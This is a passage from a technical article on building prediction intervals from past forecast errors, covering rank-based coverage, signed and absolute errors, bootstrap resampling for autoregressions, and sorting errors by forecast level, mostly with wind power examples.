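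Out-of-sample errors still leave the question of which ones to use as bounds. Suppose the n past errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all of them. It lies between the r-th and the s-th smallest past errors if at least r past errors are below it and at most s − 1 are, which means that its own rank is one of r + 1, r + 2, …, s. There are s − r such ranks, so

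P(next error lies between the r-th and s-th smallest) = (s − r)/(n + 1).

This gives the 90% found earlier for the range from the smallest to the largest of 19 errors. The calculation doesn't use the shape of the distribution, so the result is the same for skewed and symmetric errors. The guarantees of conformal prediction, covered in a later section, are based on the same argument.

By the formula, a 90% interval needs at least 19 errors, a 95% interval 39 and a 99% interval 199. Isengildina-Massa and colleagues had 15 years of errors when they made their first interval. Even the full range of 15 errors covers only 14/16, or 87.5%, which is below their 90% target for forecasts made after the harvest. Intervals taken from a histogram of the errors covered 89% on average after the harvest and 71% before it, where the target was 80%. Kernel density estimates, which smooth the errors and extend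 a little beyond the largest, covered 95% after the harvest and 82% before it.

The formula gives the average coverage over all the collections of errors the forecaster might have had. If the errors in one collection happen to be unusually small or large, its interval will cover too little or too much. If the errors are independent and the average coverage is c, the coverage of an interval built from one collection has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/(n + 2)).

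| Past errors | Bounds of the 90% interval | Standard deviation of actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | smallest and largest | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 5th and 95th smallest | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 50th and 950th smallest | 0.9 points |

### Signed and absolute errors

The intervals so far use signed errors, which distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. An alternative is to take one quantile of the absolute errors and extend the interval that far on both sides of the forecast, so it is always symmetric.

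An earlier example had a forecast of 10 and ten equally likely outcomes, with errors of −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −1, +13 and +30. If these are treated as past errors, the second smallest and second largest give an interval from 2 to 23, which covers the next outcome with probability 7/11, or 64%. The seventh smallest absolute error is 8, which gives an interval from 2 to 18, also with 64% coverage. The absolute method therefore has the correct total coverage even with skewed errors, but it leaves out one of the ten errors at the low end and two at the high end, while the signed interval leaves out one at each end.

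Bias is a greater problem. If a forecaster is always 2 to 8 points too low, with every error in that range equally likely, signed errors give an 80% interval from 2.6 to 7.4 points above the forecast. Absolute errors give an interval of ±6.8 points, which is almost three times as wide, and no outcome ever falls in its lower half.

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, tested the correction for bias in a simulation. They biased every forecast by adding one standard deviation of the series' random shocks. One step ahead, 80% intervals from the model's own variance formula covered 59% of outcomes, and those from signed error quantiles covered 78%. The correction helps only if the bias lasts, which it usually didn't in the EIA's long-range projections.

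Becker and colleagues nevertheless used absolute errors to build intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation in the G7 countries. They have few errors to work with, since each year adds just one per country and lead time. With so few, quantiles of the signed errors are erratic, and a 50% interval may lie entirely above or below the forecast. If the errors are symmetric around zero, every error helps to set both bounds, which makes the interval steadier.

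Becker and colleagues use the ninth smallest of 11 absolute errors for an 80% interval and the sixth smallest for a 50% interval. By the rank formula, these cover 9/12 = 75% and 6/12 = 50%. Applied to signed errors, the same quantile rule puts the 80% interval between the second and tenth smallest errors, which covers 8/12, or 67%. It puts the bounds of the 50% interval midway between neighbouring ranks, which covers about 42%. By this formula, signed errors therefore give about eight percentage points less coverage than absolute errors at both levels.

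That may explain much of what Becker and colleagues found in the data up to 2012. Intervals from signed errors had lower coverage, sometimes by about 10 points, but scored similarly on a measure that combines width and misses. Using the smallest and largest signed errors would have raised the coverage of the 80% interval to 10/12, or 83%, but a single extreme year would then have set each bound.

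For wind power, forcing symmetry is the worse choice, because the errors are strongly skewed and there are enough of them that it would do little to stabilize the quantile estimates.

### The sliding window

Forecasting methods improve and the quantities they forecast become more or less volatile, so old errors can be a poor guide to future ones. A sliding window keeps only the most recent errors at each lead time. A short window adapts quickly but contains few errors, and the table above shows how much this reduces coverage.

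Becker and colleagues tried windows of 4 to 11 years. Windows shorter than seven years did much worse, particularly at longer lead times, but extending the window from 8 to 11 years helped very little. They could not test longer windows because their data began in 1990. The gain may have been small because the older errors were less relevant, so the result does not mean that 11 errors are enough for a stable forecasting problem.

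A wind farm with hourly forecasts collects 999 errors at one lead time in six weeks, but they are not independent and all come from the same season. A window of a year or more covers every season, but intervals built from it adjust slowly to a new forecasting model or added turbines.

A forecaster who refits the model at each step must also choose how much data to fit it to. Williams and Goodman let the fitting sample grow. Lee and Scholtes keep it at a fixed length of w observations, because a model fitted to more data usually forecasts better, so with a growing sample the early errors would be larger than those to come. If a series varies independently around a constant level and the forecast is the average of its last m values, the error variance is σ²(1 + 1/m). This falls only from 1.03σ² to 1.01σ² as m grows from 30 to 120, so the difference is small for a simple model, but it is larger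 for one with many parameters.

A record of n observations yields n − h − w + 1 errors at a lead time of h steps. With 120 observations and w = 30, there are 90 errors one step ahead and 81 ten steps ahead. A larger w gives better forecasts but fewer errors. Lee and Scholtes found that a w of 20 to 30 worked well for a record of 120 observations.

### When the method is valid

Lee and Scholtes proved that the empirical quantiles approach the true ones as the record grows, if three conditions hold:

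- The data are stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and ergodic means that one long record eventually shows all of that behaviour.
- The forecasting method uses a fixed number of past observations.
- The error distribution is smooth around the quantile in question, without jumps or gaps.

These intervals place no conditions on the forecasting model, which may be wrong or biased, or even be an expert's judgment. The errors may also be correlated over time. But the forecaster has to remove trends and seasonal patterns from the data first, and the proof applies to long records.

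To see what happens when records are short, they simulated series of 120 observations and compared 80% intervals from the model's own formula with intervals from signed error quantiles. Some of the series were random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, so the series has no level to return to.

| Series and model | Steps ahead | Model's formula | Error quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
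| Stationary, correct model, normal errors | 1 | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Stationary, correct model, normal errors | 10 | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stationary, correct model, exponential errors | 1 | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Stationary, forecast as a random walk | 10 | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Random walk, forecast as stationary | 10 | 67.5% | 71.2% |

With exponential errors, the formula's 89.1% is close to the 89.8% calculated earlier for a Gaussian interval. Coverage from the error quantiles stayed between 71% and 78% throughout, so they protected against a wrong model or distribution but always covered too little. The rank formula explains part of the shortfall. One step ahead, the rule uses the 10th and 82nd smallest of 90 errors, which would cover 72/91 = 79.1% if the errors were exchangeable. Ten steps ahead, it would cover 78% under the same condition. But consecutive ten-step forecasts share nine of their ten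 steps, so their errors are very similar, and 81 of them carry much less information than 81 independent errors. The series in the last row also violates the stationarity condition.

Lee and Scholtes then turned to monthly real (price-adjusted) exchange rates between the dollar and nine other currencies. Economists disagree about whether such rates return to a stable level, so the right model is uncertain. With a model that assumes they do, the 80% intervals from error quantiles covered 76% to 84% of outcomes one month ahead, depending on the currency.

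### One error distribution for every forecast

All of these results concern coverage averaged over forecasts. The interval moves with the point forecast, but the distances from the forecast to its bounds are the same whether the forecast is low or high. Lee and Scholtes call this the major limitation of the method. They also show that the intervals become correct for each set of inputs if the forecasts are unbiased given those inputs, but this also requires that the spread and shape of the errors don't depend on the inputs.

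In the earlier example with error standard deviations of 2% and 10% of capacity, a large collection of past errors gives a 90% interval of ±12.8 points, slightly wider than the Gaussian one. Coverage is exactly 90% overall, but almost 100% at low forecasts, where ±3.3 points would be enough, and only 80% at mid-range forecasts. Collecting more errors would only make the estimate of ±12.8 more precise.

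## What the bootstrap adds

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much a result would vary from one sample to another by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the one available and recalculating the result for each. Resampling a list of past forecast errors gives almost the same interval as reading the quantiles off the list. The bootstrap adds more when a forecaster has to build up errors for long lead times from one-step errors, or wants to allow for uncertainty in the forecasting model's coefficients.

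### Resampling one collection of errors

In the simplest version, the forecaster draws one past error at random, adds it to the new forecast and repeats this many times. The quantiles of the simulated outcomes are the bounds of the interval. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) describes an R package that does this with 1,000 draws by default.

The ten wind power errors in the first table, in order, are −25, −8, −4, −3, −3, −2, −1, 8, 13 and 25. Each has a one in ten chance of being picked on every draw, so with many draws about 10% of the simulated errors are −25, 10% are −8, and so on. The quantiles of the simulated errors approach those of the original list, and no simulated error is larger than 25. Extra draws reduce only the noise from random drawing. With 1,000 draws, the share of simulated errors below a true 5% quantile has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

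The simulated outcomes are also slightly too close together. The variance of n independent errors around their own mean averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is 10% too low for ten errors. When Randahl and colleagues predicted voter turnout in US counties, their resampled 90% intervals covered 90.7% of the test counties, but over many splits of the data they covered slightly less than 90%.

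### Averaging the quantiles of many resamples

The forecaster can instead draw a new list of n errors, find its quantile, and average that quantile over many lists. This makes the estimate smoother. With 99 errors, the 5% quantile of the original list is the fifth smallest error. In a resample it may be the third or the eighth smallest of the original errors, so the average depends on several neighbouring errors instead of one.

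Averaging pulls the quantiles at the ends of the list inwards. A resample lacks the largest error with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 35% for ten errors and approaches 37% as n grows. Its largest value is then the second largest error or smaller, and it can never exceed the original maximum. For the ten wind power errors, the largest value averages 20 over all resamples instead of 25, and the smallest averages −19 instead of −25.

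Averaging the bounds over bootstrap resamples reduces coverage. With 19 uniformly distributed errors, the averaged bounds cover about 85% of new errors, while the range from the smallest to the largest error covers 90%. Averaging is useful for quantiles with many errors on both sides, but not for the outer bounds of an interval from a short record.

### Simulating several steps ahead

A first-order autoregression forecasts each value of a series from the one before it:

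yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where c and φ are constants and eₜ is the one-step error. Suppose that c is 2, φ is 0.6 and the latest value is 8. The forecast for the next step is 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, and for the step after that it is 2 + 0.6 × 6.8 = 6.08.

The error of the two-step forecast is e₂ + 0.6e₁, because 60% of the first step's error carries over into the second. If the past one-step errors are −1 (four times), −0.5 (twice), 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, there are 100 equally likely ways to draw the two errors. The resulting two-step errors range from −1.6 to 4.8, compared with −1 to 3 for the one-step errors. Skewness (the average cubed error divided by the cube of the standard deviation) falls from 1.3 at one step to 1.0 at two.

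Williams and Goodman's procedure would collect the two-step errors directly. Simulation uses all the one-step errors at every lead time, but it relies on the model for how much of each error carries over. If the model's φ were 0.6 but the true value were 0.9, the simulated interval twelve steps ahead would be little more than half as wide as it should be, while directly collected errors would show the larger spread.

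For nonlinear models, simulation also corrects the point forecast. Suppose the first future value is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the second is on average the square of the first. Squaring the mean forecast of 2 gives 4, but the true mean of the second value is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, therefore simulate many paths and use their mean or median as the point forecast and their quantiles as the interval.

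A day-ahead wind power forecast uses a weather forecast for the hour in question, not a chain of hourly predictions from the latest output. This type of simulation therefore doesn't apply to it directly, and forecasters instead resample the errors collected at each lead time.

### Refitting the model on simulated series

The paths above treat c and φ as known, but a forecaster has to estimate them from a limited record. The bootstrap can include this uncertainty. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, gave a procedure that, for a first-order autoregression and a record of T values, has five steps:

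1. Estimate c and φ, and calculate the residuals. Subtract their mean and multiply them by √((T − 1)/(T − 2)), because residuals are smaller than the errors of real forecasts.
2. Generate an artificial series of T values, calculating each from the one before it with the estimated c and φ and adding a residual drawn at random.
3. Fit the model to the artificial series, which gives slightly different coefficients, c\* and φ\*.
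4. Starting from the latest real value, simulate the future with c\* and φ\*, adding a newly drawn residual at each step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 1,000 times, and use the quantiles of the simulated values at each lead time as the bounds.

The table shows three illustrative rounds for the earlier example, in which the latest value is 8.

| Round | c\* | φ\* | Residuals drawn | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
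|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.52 | −1, +3 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.67 | −0.5, −1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.55 | +1.5, −0.5 | 8.1 | 6.2 |

In the first round, the one-step value is 2.4 + 0.52 × 8 − 1 = 5.56, and the two-step value is 2.4 + 0.52 × 5.56 + 3 = 8.29.

Refitting matters mainly for short records. By the approximation in the previous section, estimating two coefficients from 25 observations raises the variance of the forecast errors by about 8%, which makes the correct interval about 4% wider. With 1,000 observations, the difference in width is 0.1%. Pascual and colleagues simulated a slowly mean-reverting series with normal errors. They compared the bootstrap with the usual Gaussian formula, which ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients. For forecasts three steps ahead from 25 values, the formula's 80% intervals covered 70.0% of outcomes and the bootstrap's covered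 73.3%, so refitting closed only a third of the gap to 80%. With 100 values, the figures were 78.0% and 78.3%.

### From regression to autoregression

Stine published the method for regression in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Regression* (1985). *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (2020) describes a standard regression version. The forecaster adds resampled residuals to the fitted values, refits the regression, and compares a simulated new outcome with the refitted model's forecast. The interval extends equally far above and below the original forecast, by a quantile of the absolute differences. Using the signed differences instead would keep any skew.

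In an autoregression, unlike a regression with separate inputs, the latest values of the series are both part of the past data and the starting point of the forecast. The starting point should stay fixed across resamples, but the past data must vary for the estimated coefficients to vary. Thombs and Schucany (1990) solved this by generating each artificial series backwards in time from the real latest values, so that every series ends with them. This takes a lot of computing, and some models, including many nonlinear ones, can't be written backwards. Cao and colleagues (1997) saved computing time by not refitting the model to each resample, but their intervals therefore omit the uncertainty in the coefficients.

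Pascual and colleagues saw that the artificial series is needed only to re-estimate the coefficients, which the forecaster can then apply to the latest real values. The series therefore doesn't have to end at those values, so their procedure generates it forwards. The procedure also works for models that use past errors as well as past values.

*Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear and nonparametric autoregressions* (Pan and Politis, 2016) compares forward and backward versions of the bootstrap, and ordinary and predictive residuals. A predictive residual is the error in forecasting one observation with a model fitted to all the others. Predictive residuals therefore resemble out-of-sample errors, but the forecaster doesn't have to hold out any data. In a linear regression with two coefficients and 24 observations, they are on average about 9% larger than ordinary residuals.

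Their method also simulates forecast errors instead of future values. The forecaster generates a future value with the original coefficients, forecasts it with the refitted ones, and adds the error to the real forecast. This helps when the estimates are biased. In short series, least squares usually underestimates φ. If φ is 0.6 and there are 25 observations, the average estimate is about 0.49, so the forecasts return to the mean too quickly. The refitted coefficients are lower still, so Pascual and colleagues' simulated values return to the mean even faster, whereas adding the simulated forecast errors moves the interval back in the right direction. Other forecasters correct the coefficients for bias before simulating. According to *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020), Clements and Taylor improved coverage this way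 in 2001.

In simulations reported in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023), predictive residuals improved coverage for short series, and the improvement was larger for series of 50 values than for series of 100.

### Coverage when the errors are skewed

Pascual and colleagues tested their method on a series with shifted exponential errors. They simulated 1,000 series and 1,000 future values for each, and set the intervals' nominal coverage at 80%. The table gives the results for one-step-ahead forecasts.

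| Length of record | Method | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Gaussian | 84.6% | 3.7% | 11.7% | 2.46 |
| 25 | Bootstrap | 76.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 2.23 |
| 100 | Gaussian | 88.9% | 0.5% | 10.6% | 2.53 |
| 100 | Bootstrap | 78.6% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 2.19 |
| | True distribution | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.19 |

With 100 values, the Gaussian interval's coverage almost reaches the 89.8% calculated earlier for exponential errors. Its coverage moves further from 80% as the record grows, because a longer record improves the estimates of the coefficients and the standard deviation but doesn't change the assumed shape of the error distribution. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts* (2002) reports that the Gaussian formula also failed more badly in larger samples for regression. The bootstrap improves with more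 data, though its coverage is slightly below 80% at both lengths.

The paper also reports three-step results for this series, but they probably overstate the Gaussian formula's problems. With the true coefficients and normal errors, the formula gives a 95% interval 19.7 wide, which is also the correct width. The paper's Gaussian intervals averaged 27.7 for records of 100 values, and estimation error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Another simulated series in the paper, also with exponential errors, doesn't have this problem. Its Gaussian 80% intervals for three steps ahead, with 100 values, covered 85.2% of outcomes, with 4.3% below and 10.5% above. The bootstrap intervals covered 79.6%, with 10.0% below and 10.3% above.

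When the errors were normal, the bootstrap did worse than the Gaussian formula one step ahead. For the series in the table, with 25 values and a nominal coverage of 95%, the formula covered 93.3% and the bootstrap 91.6%. The bootstrap loses coverage here because it has to estimate the shape of the error distribution, which the formula already has right.

*Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression* (Novo and Sánchez-Sellero, 2025) compares more of the methods on a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.6. Its skewed errors come from a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is less skewed than the exponential. The next table gives the results for one-step-ahead intervals with 95% nominal coverage, based on records of 25 values.

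| Method | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92.8% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 11.8 |
| Cao and colleagues (no refitting) | 91.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| Thombs and Schucany | 93.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 12.7 |
| Pascual and colleagues | 93.5% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 12.7 |
| Pan and Politis | 94.9% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 13.8 |
| Novo and Sánchez-Sellero | 94.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 13.2 |
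| True distribution | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.0 |

The Gaussian interval's coverage was close to that of the bootstrap intervals and better than that of the version without refitting, but outcomes fell above the Gaussian interval more than twelve times as often as below it. The bootstrap methods that refit the model also missed more outcomes above than below, because 25 observations contain few of the rare high values. Pan and Politis's interval had coverage closest to 95%, but it was 15% wider than an interval from the true distribution.

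In each round, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero's own method gives every past observation a random positive weight with mean 1 and variance 1, then refits the model to the weighted data. This takes less computing than generating artificial series. They also fit the coefficients by minimizing absolute instead of squared errors. Three steps ahead, with 25 values, the method covered 93.4% of outcomes, against 92.5% for Pan and Politis's method and 90.2% for the Gaussian formula. Its intervals were again wide, averaging 17.4, compared with 14.9 under the true distribution. A second version allows the coefficients to differ between quantiles, so the spread of the errors can change with the level of the series.

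### Errors that depend on one another

All of these methods draw errors as if they were independent and had the same distribution. According to *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis* (Politis, 2003), bootstrap research mainly concerned independent data in the 1980s, and much of it turned to dependent data in the 1990s.

For an interval at a single lead time, dependence between errors makes the quantiles less certain but doesn't shift them systematically. It matters much more for a total or an average over several hours. For example, errors might have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring hours, 0.64 between hours two apart, and so on. If a forecaster then draws 24 hourly errors independently, high and low errors cancel too much, and the interval for the day's average output is only 37% as wide as it should be.

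The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive errors. Four six-hour blocks give an interval 75% as wide as it should be, because the dependence between errors is lost only where two blocks meet. Whole-day blocks keep all the dependence, but a year's record has only 365 separate days to draw from.

Blocks are less suited to forecasting a series from its latest value, because a block from last March does not continue from today's observation. *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* (2019) rules them out for one-step forecasts and uses the sieve bootstrap for comparison. The sieve bootstrap fits an autoregression with more past values as the record grows, so that the residuals are nearly independent, and then resamples the residuals. Its 95% intervals had close to nominal coverage with 200 observations. Blocks are still used within larger models. For example, *A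 Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics in Macroeconomic and Financial Time Series* (Liu and Lin, 2025) combines them with a nonlinear extension of autoregression.

### Random signs

The wild bootstrap is a way of refitting a model to artificial series when the spread of the errors varies. In each series, every observation keeps its own residual, multiplied by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, often +1 or −1 with equal probability. Observations with large errors therefore keep large errors in every series.

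The sign flips make the errors symmetric. In the first table, the forecast of 6% of capacity had an error of +8 points, and flipping the error's sign gives an output of −2%. Each error can instead be multiplied by −0.62 with probability 72% or by 1.62 with probability 28%, which preserves the average cube of the errors and therefore their skewness. But this still makes most large positive errors negative, so the quantiles are wrong.

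The wild bootstrap also does not provide an error for a new forecast, because a new forecast has no residual of its own. It can help estimate the uncertainty in the coefficients, but the interval needs future errors, which must come from another source.

Randahl and colleagues' package offers a similar option, which resamples absolute errors and gives them random signs. The resulting intervals are symmetric, like those from absolute errors in the previous section, so when errors are skewed, most misses are on one side.

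### Dividing errors by their spread

To keep the skew when the spread varies, the forecaster can divide each error by an estimate of the spread at its forecast level, resample the scaled errors, and multiply each draw by the estimated spread at the new forecast's level. An error of +4 points at a low forecast, where the standard deviation is 2, becomes a scaled error of +2. If the forecaster draws it for a mid-range forecast, where the standard deviation is 10, it becomes an error of +20 points.

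Politis and Wu estimate the spread without assuming a formula for it. At each level of the series, they average past squared deviations, giving the most weight to observations from similar levels. To simulate several steps ahead, they use the spread at each simulated value, so a path that moves into a volatile range becomes more volatile. Ordinary residuals are again too small, so Politis and Wu recommend predictive residuals.

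A model can also determine the spread from the level. Palm, Bayer and Cintra (2022), in *Prediction Intervals in the Beta Autoregressive Moving Average Model*, use the beta distribution for series between 0 and 1, where the variance is proportional to μ(1 − μ) for a forecast μ. If the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points at a forecast of 5%, it is 10.9 points at 50%. They compared five intervals in simulations, and a bootstrap interval corrected for bias and skewness performed best. They also applied their intervals to the water level of a reservoir system in São Paulo. For wind power, the model has the usual problem that the beta distribution gives zero probability to hours of no output.

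Dividing the errors by their spread corrects the interval's width at each forecast level but assumes that the errors have the same shape at every level. Wind power errors are skewed in opposite directions at low and high forecasts, so pooling them can hide the skew even after the division.

Randahl and colleagues' package can also weight the resampling so that it is more likely to draw errors from past forecasts close to the new one. The simulated errors for a low forecast then come mostly from other low forecasts, and they have the right shape and spread if the record contains enough low forecasts.

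## Sorting past errors by the level of the forecast

The simplest way to match a new forecast with errors from similar ones is to divide the forecast range into classes and keep a separate collection of errors for each. A low forecast then gets its interval from the errors of earlier low forecasts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a variable whose value the forecaster knows when making the forecast, usually the forecast level itself.
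2. Cut its range into classes that don't overlap.
3. When an outcome arrives, calculate the error of every forecast made for that hour. Put each error in the collection for its lead time and the class of its forecast, and drop the oldest error if the collection is full.
4. For a new forecast, look up the collection for its lead time and class, and add the quantiles of those errors to the forecast.

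In 2004, Pinson and Kariniotakis sorted errors into three classes of predicted power (low, medium and high). For Klim in 2010, they divided the range into five classes of equal width and kept the latest 300 errors in each class for each of 43 hourly lead times, or up to 64,500 errors in 215 collections.

### An example with three classes

The table shows invented errors for three classes at one lead time, in percentage points of capacity.

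| Class | Forecast level | Past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 20% | −9, −6, −4, −3, −2, −1, +2, +7, +16 |
| Medium | 20% to 60% | −27, −19, −12, −5, 0, +4, +11, +20, +28 |
| High | above 60% | −31, −15, −6, +1, +5, +7, +10, +13, +16 |

The range from the smallest to the largest of nine errors has 80% coverage by the rank formula. The 80% interval is therefore 3% to 28% for a forecast of 12%, 13% to 68% for a forecast of 40%, and 49% to 96% for a forecast of 80%. The interval extends further above the 12% forecast than below it, and further below the 80% forecast than above it.

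With all 27 errors pooled, the third smallest is −19 and the third largest is +16, which gives 79% coverage. Of the four errors outside that range, three are from the medium class, one is from the high class and none is from the low class.

### Why the classes must depend on the forecast

The forecaster sorts past errors by the forecast rather than the outcome, because the outcome of a new forecast is unknown and can't be used to look up its class. Sorting by outcome would also bias the errors in each class, because low outcomes tend to be those that fell short of their forecasts.

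The ten forecasts in the first table of this article show the effect. The four lowest outcomes (0, 1, 5 and 10%) were all below their forecasts, with an average error of −2.5 points, and the three highest outcomes had an average error of +11.7. But the average error was only +0.25 for the four lowest forecasts and −1 for the three highest. An interval for the forecast of 6% built from the errors of the four lowest outcomes would run from 2% to 5%, but the outcome was 14%.

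Even perfect forecasts show this bias. In the supermarket example from Tichy's *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a forecast of expected sales is always above zero, so every item that sold nothing had a forecast that was too high. The size and direction of the bias depend on the range of forecasts. Selling ten in a day probably beats the forecast for luxury cars at a small dealer but probably falls short of it for bottles of orange juice at a supermarket.

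*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for a simple case in which outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, and the best possible forecast has normal errors with variance 2/3. Among cases with outcome y, the average forecast is y/3. Outcomes of 1.5 therefore have an average forecast of 0.5 and an average error of +1, even though the average error is zero at every forecast level.

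They also simulated a forecast that was always 2.5 higher than the best one. Its average absolute error was 2.51 over all cases, compared with 0.64 for the best forecast. Among outcomes above 1.64 (about the highest 5%), it appeared better, with an average absolute error of 1.16 against 1.35.

### Choosing the variable

Besides the forecast level, Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, consider sorting past errors by the change in the forecast from one hour to the next, the absolute size of that change, and the time of day or year. They recommend considering only variables with a physical or operational link to the errors, because the errors may show a spurious dependence on others.

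Correlation is a poor guide to choosing the variable to sort errors by. Suppose errors are equally likely to be +2 or −2 at forecasts of 10% and 90%, and +20 or −20 at 50%. The correlation between forecast and error is zero, although the errors are ten times as large in the middle. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues therefore also tried normalized mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their tests on synthetic data for the New York grid, variables chosen this way led to smaller reserves than variables chosen by correlation, with the same 90% coverage.

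Sorting by a second variable multiplies the number of classes. Pinson and Kariniotakis give an example with three ranges of predicted power and two of predicted wind speed, one of them near the cut-off speed, which makes six classes. At Klim they used predicted power alone, because shutdowns were too rare to fill a class and other weather variables, such as wind direction, did not significantly affect the errors.

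Sorting errors into finer groups does not always improve the intervals. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) tested a finer division by season and hour of day for forecasts of sunlight and wind speed. The intervals became wider, and coverage under particular conditions did not improve.

### Equal widths or equal numbers

Classes of equal width collect errors at very different rates. Six of the ten forecasts in the first table are below 20% of capacity, and none is above 80%. A class that receives 60% of hourly forecasts collects 300 errors at one lead time in 500 hours, or about three weeks. A class that receives 5% takes 6,000 hours, or about eight months, and one that receives 1% takes more than three years, which is longer than the Klim record.

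A collection holding three weeks of errors covers only a few weather situations, while one that takes eight months to fill needs another eight months to lose all its outdated errors after the forecasting model changes. Collections are also slow to fill at the start. Pinson and Kariniotakis set aside the first 2,000 forecast series at Klim to fill theirs, and in that time a class with 5% of the forecasts would collect only about 100 errors.

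The alternative is to give each class the same number of forecasts. Five such classes would each collect 300 errors in about two months. But with the forecast levels in the first table, the top class would run from about 40% to 100% of capacity, combining the steep part of the power curve with the flat part near capacity.

Merging the medium and high classes in the example gives 18 errors. The second smallest and second largest are −27 and +20, and the interval between them has 79% coverage. The upper bound for a forecast of 40% falls from 68% to 60%, because the high class contains no large upward errors. For a forecast of 90%, the upper bound is 110% of capacity.

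Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues compared a single pool of errors, classes of equal width, classes with equal numbers of errors, and a nearest-neighbour method, which uses the errors of the past forecasts closest to the new one. All four reached 90% coverage on average. The single pool gave the widest intervals, and the widths from the other three methods did not differ meaningfully. Average coverage doesn't show whether one of the methods was better at particular forecast levels.

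The nearest-neighbour method has no fixed edges, but at levels where forecasts are rare it has to use errors from more distant levels. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues think this is why their intervals covered slightly too many outcomes in several areas.

### How many classes

Wide classes mix errors that differ in size. Suppose that errors are normal, that their standard deviation rises steadily from 2 points at a forecast of zero to 10 points at a forecast of 40%, and that all forecasts in this range are equally common. With plenty of data, 90% intervals from one or four classes have the following coverage at the two ends of a class:

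| Class | Coverage at its lower end | Coverage at its upper end |
|---|---|---|
| One class, 0% to 40% | almost 100% | 71% |
| Lowest of four, 0% to 10% | 99% | 79% |
| Highest of four, 30% to 40% | 94% | 86% |

Four classes give much better intervals than one, but the intervals in the lowest class are still poor because the standard deviation of the errors doubles within it. In the highest class, the standard deviation rises by only a quarter. Classes should therefore be narrowest where the standard deviation changes fastest in relative terms, so they shouldn't all have the same width.

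Narrow classes, however, contain few errors. If 1,500 independent errors are divided equally among five classes, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. With 50 classes of 30 errors each, the standard deviation is 5.3 points.

Each class must also be wide enough to contain the errors needed for the smallest probability of interest, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out. A 99% interval now needs 199 errors from a single class, and collecting them takes more than five months if the class contains 5% of hourly forecasts.

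With fewer errors, the interval will either be very wide or cover too little. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) divided 87 errors into four classes, the smallest of which had only 10 errors in some random splits. For 90% coverage, the correction for small samples uses the 92% quantile when all 87 errors are pooled. Within the classes it used the 96.5% quantile on average, and in a class of 10 it uses the largest error. Without the correction, the intervals covered about 86% in every class.

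*CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (Toccaceli, 2026) chooses the number of classes by holding out a fifth of the data at a time, forming classes from the rest and calculating the continuous ranked probability score on the held-out part. In 1,000 simulated observations whose standard deviation rose from 1 to 4, the held-out score was best with six classes. The score on the data used to form the classes could not guide the choice, because it kept improving almost without limit as the number of classes grew.

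### Jumps and impossible outcomes

Intervals jump when a forecast crosses a class edge. In the example, a forecast of 19.9% is in the low class and gets an interval of 11% to 36%, while a forecast of 20.1% is in the medium class and gets an interval of 0% to 48%. An operator who holds reserves against a shortfall would have to increase them from 9 to 20 percentage points because the forecast rose by 0.2 points. Mauch and colleagues give these jumps as a reason for fitting a single model to all forecast levels, while Pinson and Kariniotakis keep the classes but make their edges gradual.

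More classes make each jump smaller on average, but they make the quantiles noisier, so some of the jumps are due to chance.

Another problem is that an error from one forecast may be impossible for another in the same class. Suppose the errors of −9 and −6 in the low class came from forecasts of 17% and 14%. Adding them to a new forecast of 4% gives outputs of −5% and −2%. Pinson and Kariniotakis censor the distribution at zero and full capacity, so both outcomes become zero. The error of −4 also gives zero, so three of the nine simulated outcomes have zero output.

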